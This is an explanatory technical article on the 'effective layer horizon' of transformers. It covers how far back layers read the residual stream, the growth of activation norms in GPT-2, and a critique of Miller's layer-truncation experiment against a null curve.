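# How far back transformer layers read, and whether small-model interpretability results hold in larger models

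## The residual stream and the question of how far back a layer reads

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer receives a running total of what the earlier layers have produced. In principle, the last layer of a deep model can use something the first layer computed, but it may not do so in practice. The effective layer horizon, a term from the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, is the smallest number of preceding layers whose outputs each layer must receive to keep the model's behaviour essentially unchanged.

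How far back a layer reads matters mostly to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain, component by component, how a trained network produces its outputs. Researchers have done much of their most detailed work on small models, which are easier to analyze. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers, hoping to find patterns that would apply to larger models such as GPT-3, which has 96. If layers in deep models use earlier layers differently from layers in shallow models, some findings from small models may not hold in larger ones.

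### How a pre-norm transformer runs

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. This vector is the token's embedding. It is also the starting value of the residual stream: the running sum, at each token position, of the embedding and everything the layers have written so far. (To "write" is to add a vector to the stream; to "read" is to take the stream as input.)

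Each layer has two sublayers. The first, the attention sublayer, moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, then copies a transformed version of their vectors to the current position in proportion to those weights. The heads of one layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works at each position separately. It passes the vector through a wide bank of neurons and projects the result back to the width of the stream.

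Before either sublayer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales a copy of it to a standard size. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer $l$ as follows:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the two sublayers. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

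In this arrangement, called the pre-norm transformer, each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalised stream. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. In the notation of *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a post-norm sublayer $f$ turns its input $x$ into $\mathrm{Norm}(f(x) + x)$, while a pre-norm sublayer produces $f(\mathrm{Norm}(x)) + x$. Designers switched because post-norm models are hard to train. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* proves that, at the start of training, post-norm produces large gradients near the output layer, which make high learning rates unstable, and that pre-norm avoids this. The switch also affected interpretability, because a post-norm model rescales the whole accumulated stream after every sublayer, whereas in a pre-norm model, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes, normalisation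 never acts on the stream itself.

Two pre-norm models come up often in this literature. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. GPT-2 small is weak by present standards, but its weights are public and it runs on almost any computer, so it became a standard subject for circuit research such as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*.

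### Every layer's input is a sum

Unrolling the update equations shows what a layer receives. The stream that enters layer 1 is $h_1 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0$, where $h_0$ is the embedding. Putting that through layer 1 gives $h_2 = h_0 + a_0 + m_0 + a_1 + m_1$. Continuing in the same way,

$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{j=0}^{l-1} (a_j + m_j).$$

In GPT-2 small, the last layer's attention sublayer therefore reads the embedding plus 22 earlier outputs. In GPT-2 XL, it reads the embedding plus 94. *ARLoop* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2026) derives the same sum sublayer by sublayer and points out that every earlier output enters it with a fixed coefficient of one, so the architecture does not discount older outputs. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design, pre-norm residual connections, as standard in modern language models.

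Commenters on *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, point out that although the stream at any point is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, the model's output is not a sum over separate paths from input to output. The sublayers are nonlinear, so applying an MLP to $h_0 + a_0$ does not give the MLP of $h_0$ plus the MLP of $a_0$. The terms of the sum also depend on each other, because layer 20 computes its output from a stream that already includes the outputs of layers 0 to 19.

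Normalisation adds a further complication because it divides the whole stream by a single number that depends on the whole stream, so removing one old term changes the scale of all the others. Elhage and colleagues set this aside, reasoning that normalisation can be merged into the neighbouring weights except for a variable scaling factor. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* treats normalisation as an obstacle to interpretability because it adds nonlinearity and ties components more closely together. Anyone who removes old outputs from a layer's input has to decide whether to recompute the scaling factor or keep the original.

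Elhage and colleagues give reasons to think that a layer can read what much earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. They multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. The stream also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so different layers can use different parts of it, and information stays in the stream unless another layer deletes it.

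But deletion may be common. The same authors found hints that some neurons and heads clear space by writing the negative of what they read, and they expect strong competition for space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model the preceding neurons outnumber the dimensions by 100 to 1. A later layer also receives only the sum of earlier outputs, not the separate terms. According to *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026), for example, layer 30 cannot selectively re-read the output of layer 3 unless that information has survived every addition in between. The stream also tends to grow with depth, so an old contribution of constant size makes up a shrinking share of it. The architecture allows long-range reading but doesn't guarantee it, so only experiments on trained models can show how much occurs.

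### Circuits, ablations and effects

A *circuit* is a small set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models. A head in the first layer records, at each position, which token came just before. A head in the second layer uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If the text already contains "Mrs Potter", the circuit makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Mrs".

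Researchers test such claims by changing activations in a running model. *Ablation* replaces an activation with an uninformative value, such as zero, a mean over data, or the value from another input. For example, Csordás and colleagues replace the stream at one token and one layer with its average over many maths problems, to find the layer after which the model no longer uses that token. The choice of replacement matters because zeros can give later layers an input unlike any in training, while a mean keeps the typical size and direction and removes only what was specific to this text.

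*Edge patching* is more selective. It changes what one component receives from one earlier component, while other components still receive the original output. Joseph Miller tested Turner's idea on GPT-2 and published his code on GitHub under the name UFO-101. The code labels these connections in the form "MLP 1->MLP 4". Patching that edge changes only the layer-1 MLP's contribution to the layer-4 MLP's input.

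The last two terms describe measurements. The *direct effect* of an earlier layer on a later one is the change in the later layer when the earlier layer's output is removed only from the later layer's input. The *total effect* is the change when the earlier layer is removed entirely and the consequences pass through all the layers in between. Csordás and colleagues measure total effects by skipping a layer and letting every later layer recompute. They measure direct effects by subtracting a layer's contribution from the inputs of later layers without passing the change on.

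The direct and total effects can be very different. Suppose layer 2 detects that a sentence is in French, layer 5 reads this and writes its own version, and layer 9 reads only the version from layer 5. The direct effect of layer 2 on layer 9 is then zero, but the total effect may be large. The horizon concerns only direct reading, so a model with a short horizon can still depend heavily on its early layers, as long as layers in between relay the information.

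### Turner's definition

Turner starts from a shortened version of the stream. Let $\mathrm{attn}_i(x)$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_i(x)$ be the outputs of layer $i$ when the original model runs on input $x$. The *layer-truncated residual stream* from layer $n_1$ to layer $n_2$ is

$$h_{n_1:n_2}(x) = \sum_{i=n_1}^{n_2} \big(\mathrm{attn}_i(x) + \mathrm{MLP}_i(x)\big).$$

For a whole number $k > 0$, suppose we replace the usual stream $h_n(x)$ with $h_{(n-k):n}(x)$ for every $n \geq k$. The *effective layer horizon* is the smallest $k$ for which this replacement leaves the model's outputs or capabilities "qualitatively unchanged".

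Some value of $k$ always qualifies, because the procedure cuts nothing when $k$ equals the number of layers. The interesting case is a horizon well below the full depth. A horizon of 1 would mean that every circuit runs through every layer. A circuit that goes straight from the input to the last layer can matter only if the horizon is as long as the model is deep. A low horizon would force computation into long serial chains, so Turner saw it as evidence against the view that residual networks behave like collections of much shallower networks.

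The definition leaves much to the experimenter, including what counts as "qualitatively unchanged". One could require that the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) stay within some margin, or that its scores on a set of tasks remain similar. These criteria can disagree, because an average over ordinary text can hide damage to a rare skill. A horizon based on loss would then be too short for that skill. Comparing models is harder still, because a deeper model usually starts with a lower loss, and the same increase may be more serious in one model than in the other.

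The indices are also imprecise. A sum from $n-k$ to $n$ covers $k+1$ layers and includes the output of layer $n$, which does not exist yet when layer $n$ starts. Either $h_n$ has to mean the stream after layer $n$, or the sum should stop one layer earlier. Turner acknowledges a related simplification, which is that the attention and MLP sublayers of one layer need different truncated streams because the MLP also reads what attention has just written. Miller's code handles this by counting sublayers, so at a horizon of one layer, an MLP receives the attention output of its own layer and the MLP output of the layer before.

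Turner's sum omits the embedding. Taken literally, this means no layer from $k$ onwards can read directly which token it is working on. Miller's code makes no exception for the embedding either. This could change the measured horizon a lot. If late layers use the embedding but nothing that layers 0 to 20 wrote, a test will give a long horizon if it discards the embedding and a short one if it keeps it. Yao and colleagues build a model whose layers read only a window of recent outputs, but they keep the embedding available at every depth.

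Turner's definition also doesn't account for how errors build up across layers. Its truncated stream uses outputs from the original, undisturbed run, so an error that truncation causes in layer 10 would never reach layer 11. Running the layers in order, each on its own truncated input, lets errors build up and is the more demanding test. Turner's sum also in effect sets old outputs to zero, whereas Miller replaces them with means. The definition leaves open whether the final read-out should receive the truncated stream too, as it does in Miller's code. Two people could therefore follow Turner's definition and report different horizons for the same model.

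### A fixed number of layers or a fixed share of depth

Turner asked whether models have a horizon and, if so, how it changes with model depth. Two simple possibilities are a *fixed horizon*, which spans about the same number of layers in shallow and deep models, and a *proportional horizon*, which spans about the same fraction of total depth.

Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon is fixed at 15 layers. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so any layer could use any earlier one directly. In GPT-2 XL, layer 40 would depend directly only on layers 25 to 39, and information from earlier layers would reach it through those. If the horizon were instead a third of the model's depth, it would be 4 layers in GPT-2 small, 16 in GPT-2 XL and 32 in a model as deep as GPT-3. Even in GPT-2 small, information from the first layers would then have to pass through intermediate layers to reach the last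 ones.

The two cases have different implications for research on small models. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small includes a head in layer 10 that reads directly from layer 0. If the horizon is fixed and longer than 12 layers, such a link might be impossible between the first and last layers of a deeper model, and researchers couldn't learn this from the small model. The deeper model could still perform the same behaviour, but it would need intermediate components that the 12-layer circuit lacks. If the horizon is proportional, such components should already appear in the small model, and its circuits would be a better guide to the layout of circuits in larger models.

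How far back layers read also affects how much work it takes to search for circuits. A 48-layer model has 1,128 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and a horizon of 10 layers would leave 425 of them, or 38%, to examine for direct connections. In a 96-layer model with the same horizon, the share falls to 20%. If the horizon doubles along with the depth, the share stays at about 38%.

Both descriptions may be wrong. The horizon could grow with depth but less than proportionally, or it could depend more on the width of the stream or on training than on the number of layers. GPT-2 XL is both wider and deeper than GPT-2 small, so a difference between them would not by itself show that depth was the cause.

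## Estimating the horizon from activation norms

The easiest way to estimate a horizon is to run some text through a model and record the norm of the residual stream at each layer. The norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As the stream grows, an earlier layer's output makes up a smaller share of it, and beyond some distance that share may be too small to matter. Turner's idea of a horizon started from this argument.

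### How fast the stream grows

Turner noticed the growth in GPT-2 XL, and Stefan Heimersheim, another interpretability researcher, independently noticed it in GPT-2 small. In 2023 they studied it together by running dozens of short texts through GPT-2 XL and recording the norm of the residual stream at every layer and at every position except the first. GPT-4 had written most of the texts to resemble GPT-2's training data. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, or almost 5 in total. The outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers grew at about the same rate, although the attention outputs fell behind after roughly layer 30.

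Heimersheim and Turner then compared GPT-2 models, Meta's OPT models, and the GPT-Neo and Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. In most of them, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, it grew faster than exponentially, meaning the growth rate rose with depth. Heimersheim and Turner were surprised that the norm fell in the later layers of some EleutherAI models.

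The first position in a text is an exception in most of these models. In GPT-2 XL, its norm rises steeply, stays high and then drops near the final layer. Heimersheim and Turner excluded it because it would have distorted their averages. The effect also occurs in newer models. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports a 310-fold peak in the first position's norm at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B.

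### Why the stream grows

Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that adding a layer output to the stream increases its squared norm even when the two are at right angles. The stream shrinks only when outputs point against it, which is unlikely to happen repeatedly by chance in a space with many dimensions. But Heimersheim and Turner calculated how much GPT-2 XL's stream would grow if each output were uncorrelated with it, and the result was far below the growth they had observed. The outputs must therefore point partly along the existing stream.

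Normalisation gives every sublayer an input of the same size, so it is also unclear how later layers write larger vectors. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations. Later layers might have weights that produce larger outputs, or some property of the stream that survives normalisation, such as the number of distinct features in it, might increase with depth and make the outputs larger.

To test this, they fed random vectors of a standard size into each MLP. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs still grew by about 4.5% per layer even though the inputs no longer depended on depth, so the growth there must come at least partly from the weights. For attention, they measured the norms of the matrices that determine what each head copies. These norms grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

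The evidence has gaps. The random vectors produced much larger MLP outputs than real text did, partly because they activated about four times as many neurons. No MLP weight matrix grew fast enough to explain the growth alone. One contributor was the share of active neurons, which rose between layer 5 and about layer 20.

The growth could also come from the normalisation step, which includes learned weights of its own. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) writes RMSNorm, the version that most current models use, as

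$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x; \gamma) = \gamma \odot \frac{\sqrt{d}\,x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ is a learned vector of gains, one for each dimension. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Heimersheim and Turner had merged the gains into the neighbouring weights, so their results don't show which of the two grew.

Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined the gains directly in 16 language models. The gains before or after the MLP grew with depth in most of the models, but showed no clear trend in Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 or Gemma 7B. The attention gains showed little or no trend in any model. Larger gains before an MLP enlarge its input and usually its output, so the result suggests that models much newer than GPT-2 also learn to write larger vectors in later layers. This evidence is indirect, because smaller weights after the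 gain could cancel its effect.

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that training produces this growth because overshadowing old information is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector $v$, a layer has to write $-v$ at exactly the right size, but it reads only a normalised copy of the stream, which shows the direction of $v$ and not its original size. A layer doesn't need to know that size to write new information 4.5% larger than the previous layer did, and the old information gradually becomes a smaller share of the stream.

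This would also explain the first position, which cannot receive information from any other position. Its stream is the same for every text that starts with the same token, so a model can learn the stream's exact size and delete from it accurately. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that the EleutherAI models with falling norms might also have learned to predict the scale.

Heimersheim and Turner offered all this as a guess. One difficulty is that training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should discourage exponentially growing weights. They first took this as a sign that the growth must bring some benefit, but later noted that developers often exempt the normalisation gains from weight decay, so a model could increase its outputs through the gains without penalty. Srivastava and Kanan instead propose that the gains give each layer information about its depth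 in the model. They don't regard growth as a defect, and their own design, which makes the stream grow even more, reached a lower loss than standard pre-norm models.

### From growth rate to halving distance

In a hypothetical example from Turner, the stream has norm 100 at layer 0, and the MLP there writes a vector of norm 5, which is 5% of the stream's norm. If the stream's norm grows by a factor of 1.05 per layer, it reaches $100 \times 1.05^{30} \approx 432$ after 30 layers. The old vector still has norm 5, which is now only about 1.2% of the stream's norm.

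The same reasoning gives a *halving distance*, the number of layers after which an old output's share of the stream has fallen by half. If the stream grows by a factor $g$ per layer, a share $s_0$ becomes $s_0 g^{-k}$ after $k$ layers. Setting $g^{-k} = 1/2$ gives

$$k_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}.$$

At $g = 1.045$ the halving distance is about 16 layers, or a third of GPT-2 XL's depth.

In GPT-2 small, Heimersheim measured the standard deviation of the stream's entries, which is proportional to the norm in these models. It rose from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last, or about three doublings over 11 steps. The norm therefore grew by an average factor of about 1.2 per layer, and the halving distance is just under 4 layers, again about a third of the model's depth.

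The agreement has a simple cause. If the stream grows by a total factor $G$ over $L$ layers at a constant rate, then

$$k_{1/2} = L\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln G}.$$

If activation norms grow by the same total factor in shallow and deep models, the halving distance is the same fraction of depth in each. The norm grows by a factor of about 8 in GPT-2 small, and would do the same in GPT-2 XL if its rate of 1.045 per layer held throughout. This suggests that the horizon is proportional to depth rather than a fixed number of layers. Neither Heimersheim nor Turner made this calculation, and it rests on only two models from one family. The growth rate in GPT-2 small also increases with depth, so its average is a rough summary.

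There is also no reason why an output should stop mattering when its share has halved. If the cut-off were a tenth of the original share, the estimated horizon would be 52 layers in GPT-2 XL and 12 in GPT-2 small, enough to cover the whole of each model. The cut-off changes the length of the estimated horizon but not the ratio between the two models, so norms are more useful for comparing models than for finding any one model's horizon. The halving distance for GPT-2 XL does fall within the range of 10 to 25 layers where the loss changed fastest in Miller's truncation experiment.

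Figliolia and Millidge provide some further evidence. As baselines for a new architecture, they trained five models with 18 to 40 layers and roughly equal parameter counts, then added up the angles through which successive layers turned the stream. The total angle grew less than proportionally with depth, so an average layer turned the stream less in a deeper model. If old information fades as later layers turn the stream away from it, that information should last for more layers in a deeper model. But depth may not be the only cause, because Figliolia and Millidge kept the parameter counts similar by making the deeper models narrower, reducing the width from 1,408 dimensions to 928.

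### The sizes of old and new writes

Turner also said that slower norm growth would probably shorten the horizon. This seems to contradict his opening argument. If growth makes old outputs fade, slower growth should lengthen the horizon. In the formula above, reducing the growth rate from 1.045 to 1.02 increases the halving distance from 16 layers to 35.

Turner did not explain the remark, and it may be a slip. It would be true only if the stream grows slowly because layers delete old information. If each layer shrinks everything already in the stream by 4.3% and adds enough new material to restore the original norm, the stream doesn't grow, but an old output still loses half its size in about 16 layers. Slow or even negative growth, as in some of the EleutherAI models, is therefore compatible with either a long or a short horizon.

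The stream's growth is also not quite the right quantity even when nothing is deleted. Let $w_i$ be the output of an old layer and $w_j$ the output of a recent one. A later layer receives both after normalisation has divided the whole stream by a single number. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) uses this fact to split a model's final normalised stream into a sum of separately scaled outputs. Because the divisor is the same for every term, it cancels when one output is compared with another. Apart from the effect of the gains on particular dimensions, what matters is the ratio of write norms,

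$$\frac{\lVert w_i \rVert}{\lVert w_j \rVert}.$$

In an idealised model from Figliolia and Millidge, the stream starts with norm 1 and each layer adds a vector of norm 1 at right angles to everything already there. After $l$ layers the stream has norm $\sqrt{1+l}$, so after 99 layers it has norm 10. The outputs of layer 1 and layer 99 each have a tenth of that norm, so the stream's growth has given new information no advantage over old.

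The halving distance, meaning the number of layers after which an old output is half as large as a new one, should therefore be calculated from the growth rate of the output norms. In GPT-2 XL this makes little difference, because the outputs grow about as fast as the residual stream. An output from 16 layers ago is about half as large as a recent one of the same type, at least until attention outputs start to grow more slowly around layer 30.

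In Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, the two rates differ. Csordás and colleagues ran ten maths problems through the model and compared the norm of each layer's output with the norm of the stream it was added to:

$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert}{\lVert h_l \rVert}.$$

The norm of the residual stream grew rapidly, while the norms of the layers' writes to it grew more slowly. The size of the writes relative to the stream was fairly steady in the first half of the model, fell sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. In most of the second half, each write is therefore small compared with what the earlier layers have accumulated. If a layer there could read only the last few outputs, it would lose most of its input by norm. This suggests a longer horizon than the growth of the stream alone would imply.

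Csordás and colleagues attribute such dilution to how pre-norm models are initialised and trained. At the start of training, all layers write vectors of about the same size, so later layers contribute relatively less. Training can correct this by increasing later layers' weights, but weight decay works against it. Figliolia and Millidge add that a layer cannot scale its output to match each token's stream, because normalisation removes the stream's norm from the layer's input. The layer can only learn an output size that suits the average token, and this will be too small where the stream is unusually large. A horizon based on average norms could therefore be wrong for many individual tokens.

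The pattern also varies between models. Csordás and colleagues found a similar drop in the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the contributions of later layers were steadier, particularly in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early layers contributed less than the late ones, the reverse of Llama. Because these models differ, the proportional scaling in the two GPT-2 models may not extend to other families.

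Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, most layers in the first half wrote vectors that pointed partly against the stream, which they interpret as erasing information. Layers in the second half mostly strengthened what was already there. Both effects complicate an estimate based on norms. Erasure removes old information without making the stream grow, while strengthening keeps old information in the stream but makes the estimate count it as a recent layer's output.

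### Why norm is not influence

Even a correct ratio of write norms measures only how much of each output is available to a later layer. How much the layer uses depends on its reading weights. For example, in a stream with two dimensions, an old layer might write $(1, 0)$ and a recent layer $(0, 10)$. Their sum is $(1, 10)$, and rescaling it to length 1 gives about $(0.1, 1)$. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each entry by a weight and adds the results. With weights $(10, 0)$, its input is about $10 \times 0.1 + 0 \times 1 = 1$, all of which comes from the old vector, even though the recent vector is ten times as long.

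The same example shows why size still matters. If the neuron's weights were $(10, 1)$ instead, a change in direction of less than 6 degrees, half of its input would come from the recent vector. The smaller an old vector becomes relative to the rest of the stream, the closer a layer's weights must be to orthogonal to everything else to read it.

A real stream has far more dimensions. GPT-2 XL's has 1,600, so the projection of a random vector onto any given direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{1600}$, or one fortieth, of the vector's length. In Turner's example, a set of weights perfectly aligned with the old vector would pick up a signal of 5 from it. If the rest of the stream pointed in a random direction, it would add interference of about 2.5 when the stream has norm 100, and about 11 when it has norm 432. The signal would start out twice as strong as the interference, equal it after about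 14 layers, and end up less than half as strong.

But trained models do not write in random directions. If later layers do not write along an old vector's direction, the vector can remain readable at any distance. A layer in between can also amplify it, as Heimersheim suggested models might do for information used much later. Two models with identical norms at every layer could therefore have very different horizons.

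## Measuring the horizon by cutting off older layers

Activation norms show how large an old output still is when it reaches a later layer, but not whether that layer uses it. A more direct test is to remove the old outputs and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Miller ran this test on GPT-2, and Turner published the results alongside his definition of the horizon.

### Miller's experiment on GPT-2

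The latest version of Miller's UFO-101 script, from August 2024, uses the first 100 texts from Pile-10k, a small sample of the Pile, which is a large public dataset for training language models. The script puts a start-of-text marker before each text and keeps the first 100 tokens.

The script then runs the texts through the unmodified GPT-2 XL and records the loss. At each token the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. The average was 3.1418, which is about the loss of a model that always chooses evenly among 23 tokens. The script also records the average output of every attention head and every MLP at each token position across the 100 texts. It later uses these averages to replace the outputs it removes.

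Next, the script imposes a horizon of $k$ layers on the model. At a horizon of 10, for example, the attention heads in layer 30 receive the actual outputs of layers 20 to 29, but only the averages for layers 0 to 19 and the embedding. The script starts at a horizon of 0, where every sublayer receives only averages, and increases the horizon one layer at a time until it covers the whole model. At each horizon, it runs all 100 texts again and records the loss.

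With the shortest horizons, GPT-2 XL had a loss of nearly 9, close to the loss of about 10.8 it would have if it gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability. As the horizon grew, the loss fell smoothly towards the baseline of 3.1418, and it fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25. Miller thought the importance of earlier layers decayed roughly exponentially with distance, as Turner had predicted. He also tried GPT-2 small and reported that it seemed too small to have a horizon.

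These are informal results from two models in one family. The test covered fewer than 10,000 predicted tokens, and Miller published no error bars or repeat runs. He also didn't say how much extra loss is acceptable, so the resulting curve doesn't give a horizon for GPT-2 XL.

Miller did not see a horizon in GPT-2 small, which fits a fixed horizon somewhat better than one proportional to depth. The steep part of GPT-2 XL's curve lies between 21% and 52% of its depth. If the horizon were proportional, the steep part in GPT-2 small should lie between about 2.5 and 6 layers, and the loss should level off well before layer 12. The estimate based on norm growth instead favors a proportional horizon. Miller's result is weak evidence, though, because he gave no figures for GPT-2 small and a short model leaves little room for a curve to level off.

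### How AutoCircuit cuts a connection

Miller's script uses AutoCircuit, a Python library he wrote for edge patching. He explains the method in *How To Do Patching Fast*. The library first collects a replacement output for every component. During the main run, it stores each component's current output. Before a component reads the stream, the library adds the difference between the replacement and the current output for every connection the experimenter wants to cut.

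Let $y_s$ be the current output of an earlier component $s$, and let $p_s$ be its replacement. The input to a later component $d$ is then

$$x_d = \sum_s y_s + \sum_s m_{sd}\,(p_s - y_s).$$

The number $m_{sd}$ is called a mask. A mask of 0 keeps the current output, and a mask of 1 swaps it for the replacement. Every connection has its own mask, and the library applies them all in one operation, so cutting hundreds of connections at once is practical. Miller's script imposes a horizon by setting the mask to 1 on every connection that reads an output more than $k$ layers old.

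The method works only if the model adds outputs to the stream without normalising them, as Miller confirmed to a commenter. Pre-norm models such as GPT-2 meet this condition. The library changes each sublayer's input before the sublayer normalises it, so the scaling factor appears to come from the truncated stream, not the original.

This rescaling can also distort the stream. An average output is usually shorter than a real one, because the parts that differ between texts partly cancel. A stream made mostly of averages is therefore smaller than usual, and normalisation enlarges the few real outputs that remain in it. At short horizons, some of the extra loss may come from this enlargement rather than from missing information. Repeating the test on a model without normalisation would be one way to check. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Khara and colleagues,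 2025) extended a method for removing normalisation so that it works on GPT-2 XL.

### Where the code departs from the definition

Turner's definition deletes the outputs of older layers, but Miller's code replaces them with averages. The source code in AutoCircuit's *Ablation activations* shows that the library collects these averages from ordinary runs over the whole dataset, so they still contain whatever the texts have in common.

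Miller's averages preserve information about position, for example, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding and the averages are separate for each position. Even at a horizon of one layer, the last layer can still read a token's position from the averaged embedding. If the script deleted the embedding, the last layer would have to get the position from the layer before it. Averaging also barely changes the outputs at the first position, since they are the same for every text that starts with the same marker, while deleting them would remove some of the largest vectors in the model. Deletion should therefore give higher losses at short horizons and a longer measured horizon.

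The code and the definition also differ in how errors carry forward. According to AutoCircuit's *Graph utils*, the library stores outputs "during the current forward pass", and according to its *Patch wrapper*, each component updates this store with its own output. In Miller's code, later layers therefore appear to read recomputed outputs, so errors can compound from layer to layer, which Turner's definition rules out.

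Compounding errors should increase the loss most at short horizons, where nearly every layer is missing some of its input. As the horizon grows, the loss would stay high for longer, then fall steeply once the errors became too small to build up. Miller's curve has roughly this shape, although it could have other causes.

Giving each layer original outputs avoids compounding, but if the final read-out also received only original outputs, the truncated layers would have no effect on the prediction. The loss would depend only on which original outputs the read-out received. So the read-out must receive the layers' new outputs, each computed from a truncated set of original ones. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler version for single pairs of layers. It subtracts one layer's contribution from a later layer's input, recomputes only that later layer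 and measures the change there.

Miller's code also truncates the final read-out. At a horizon of 10, the read-out receives the current outputs of the last 10 layers and averages for the other 38. Suppose layer 20 detects a common phrase and writes a vector that directly makes the next word more likely. This vector can improve the prediction even if no later layer reads it. Truncating the read-out removes the vector, so the loss goes up as if a later layer had needed it. A model whose layers read only their nearest neighbours could therefore still have a loss well above the baseline until the horizon covered almost all its layers.

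### Layers near the input escape the restriction

Turner also noticed that the loss falls as the horizon grows partly because the test restricts fewer layers. A horizon of 10 leaves layers 0 to 9 unchanged, since they have no layers far enough back to cut off, and a horizon of 25 leaves more than half of GPT-2 XL unchanged. Turner concluded that changes in GPT-2 XL's horizon mean less beyond about 25 layers.

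As the horizon grows, each layer that is still restricted also loses fewer earlier layers. At a horizon of 25, layer 47 loses 22 earlier layers, but layer 26 loses only layer 0. The curve would therefore flatten at longer horizons even if a layer depended as much on distant layers as on near ones.

### The curve to expect if distance did not matter

It is possible to work out how large this effect is by counting pairs of an earlier and a later layer. In a model with $L$ layers, $L-d$ pairs lie $d$ layers apart. A horizon of $k$ cuts all pairs that are more than $k$ layers apart, and their number is

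$$C(k) = \sum_{d=k+1}^{L-1} (L-d) = \frac{(L-k)(L-k-1)}{2}.$$

For GPT-2 XL, this gives the following numbers:

| Horizon | Pairs cut | Share of all 1,128 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,128 | 100% |
| 5 | 903 | 80% |
| 10 | 703 | 62% |
| 25 | 253 | 22% |
| 40 | 28 | 2% |

Suppose every cut connection added the same amount to the loss, regardless of its length. The extra loss would then be proportional to $C(k)$. Increasing the horizon from 0 to 1 would restore 47 connections, the next step would restore 46, and the last would restore only one. The resulting convex curve would fall quickly at first and then level off, much like exponential decay, even though distance has no effect. A measured curve has to differ from this null curve before it can count as evidence for a horizon.

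In Miller's experiment, the loss unexpectedly fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25. On the null curve, it should fall fastest at the very beginning, because an average step restores 42.5 connections between horizons of 0 and 10 but 30 between 10 and 25. If importance decayed exponentially with distance, the beginning would be steeper still, because the first steps restore the shortest and most important connections.

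The likely reason is that a model with a very short horizon is too badly damaged for a few restored connections to help. Its loss is already close to that of a model that has no information about the text, so it can't get much worse, and compounding errors keep it high. This ceiling and the compounding errors would distort the curve whether or not distance mattered. The overall shape of Miller's curve therefore doesn't establish exponential decay, or any other relationship between distance and importance.

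A partial correction is to divide each fall in the loss by the number of connections that caused it. If $E(k)$ is the loss at horizon $k$, the average cost of losing a connection that spans $k$ layers is

$$w(k) = \frac{E(k-1) - E(k)}{L-k}.$$

In GPT-2 XL, increasing $k$ from 9 to 10 restores 38 connections, while increasing it from 39 to 40 restores only 8. If the loss fell by the same amount in both steps, an average connection spanning 40 layers would be nearly five times as important as one spanning 10. A plot of $w(k)$ would show this difference, which is easy to miss in the original curve.

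The correction assumes that the effects of separate cuts add up, and often they won't. Two old layers might carry the same information, so that cutting both does a lot of harm even though cutting either one alone does none. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) presents a way to separate the effects of single layers from effects that require three or more layers together. Cutting 703 connections at once is bound to produce both kinds of effect, so $w(k)$ is only a rough summary.

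The null curve also causes trouble when researchers compare models. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers, and a horizon of 6 cuts 15 of them, or 23%. In GPT-2 XL, a horizon of 24 cuts 276 pairs, or 24%. In both cases the horizon is half the model's depth, and in general the share of connections cut is roughly

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)^2.$$

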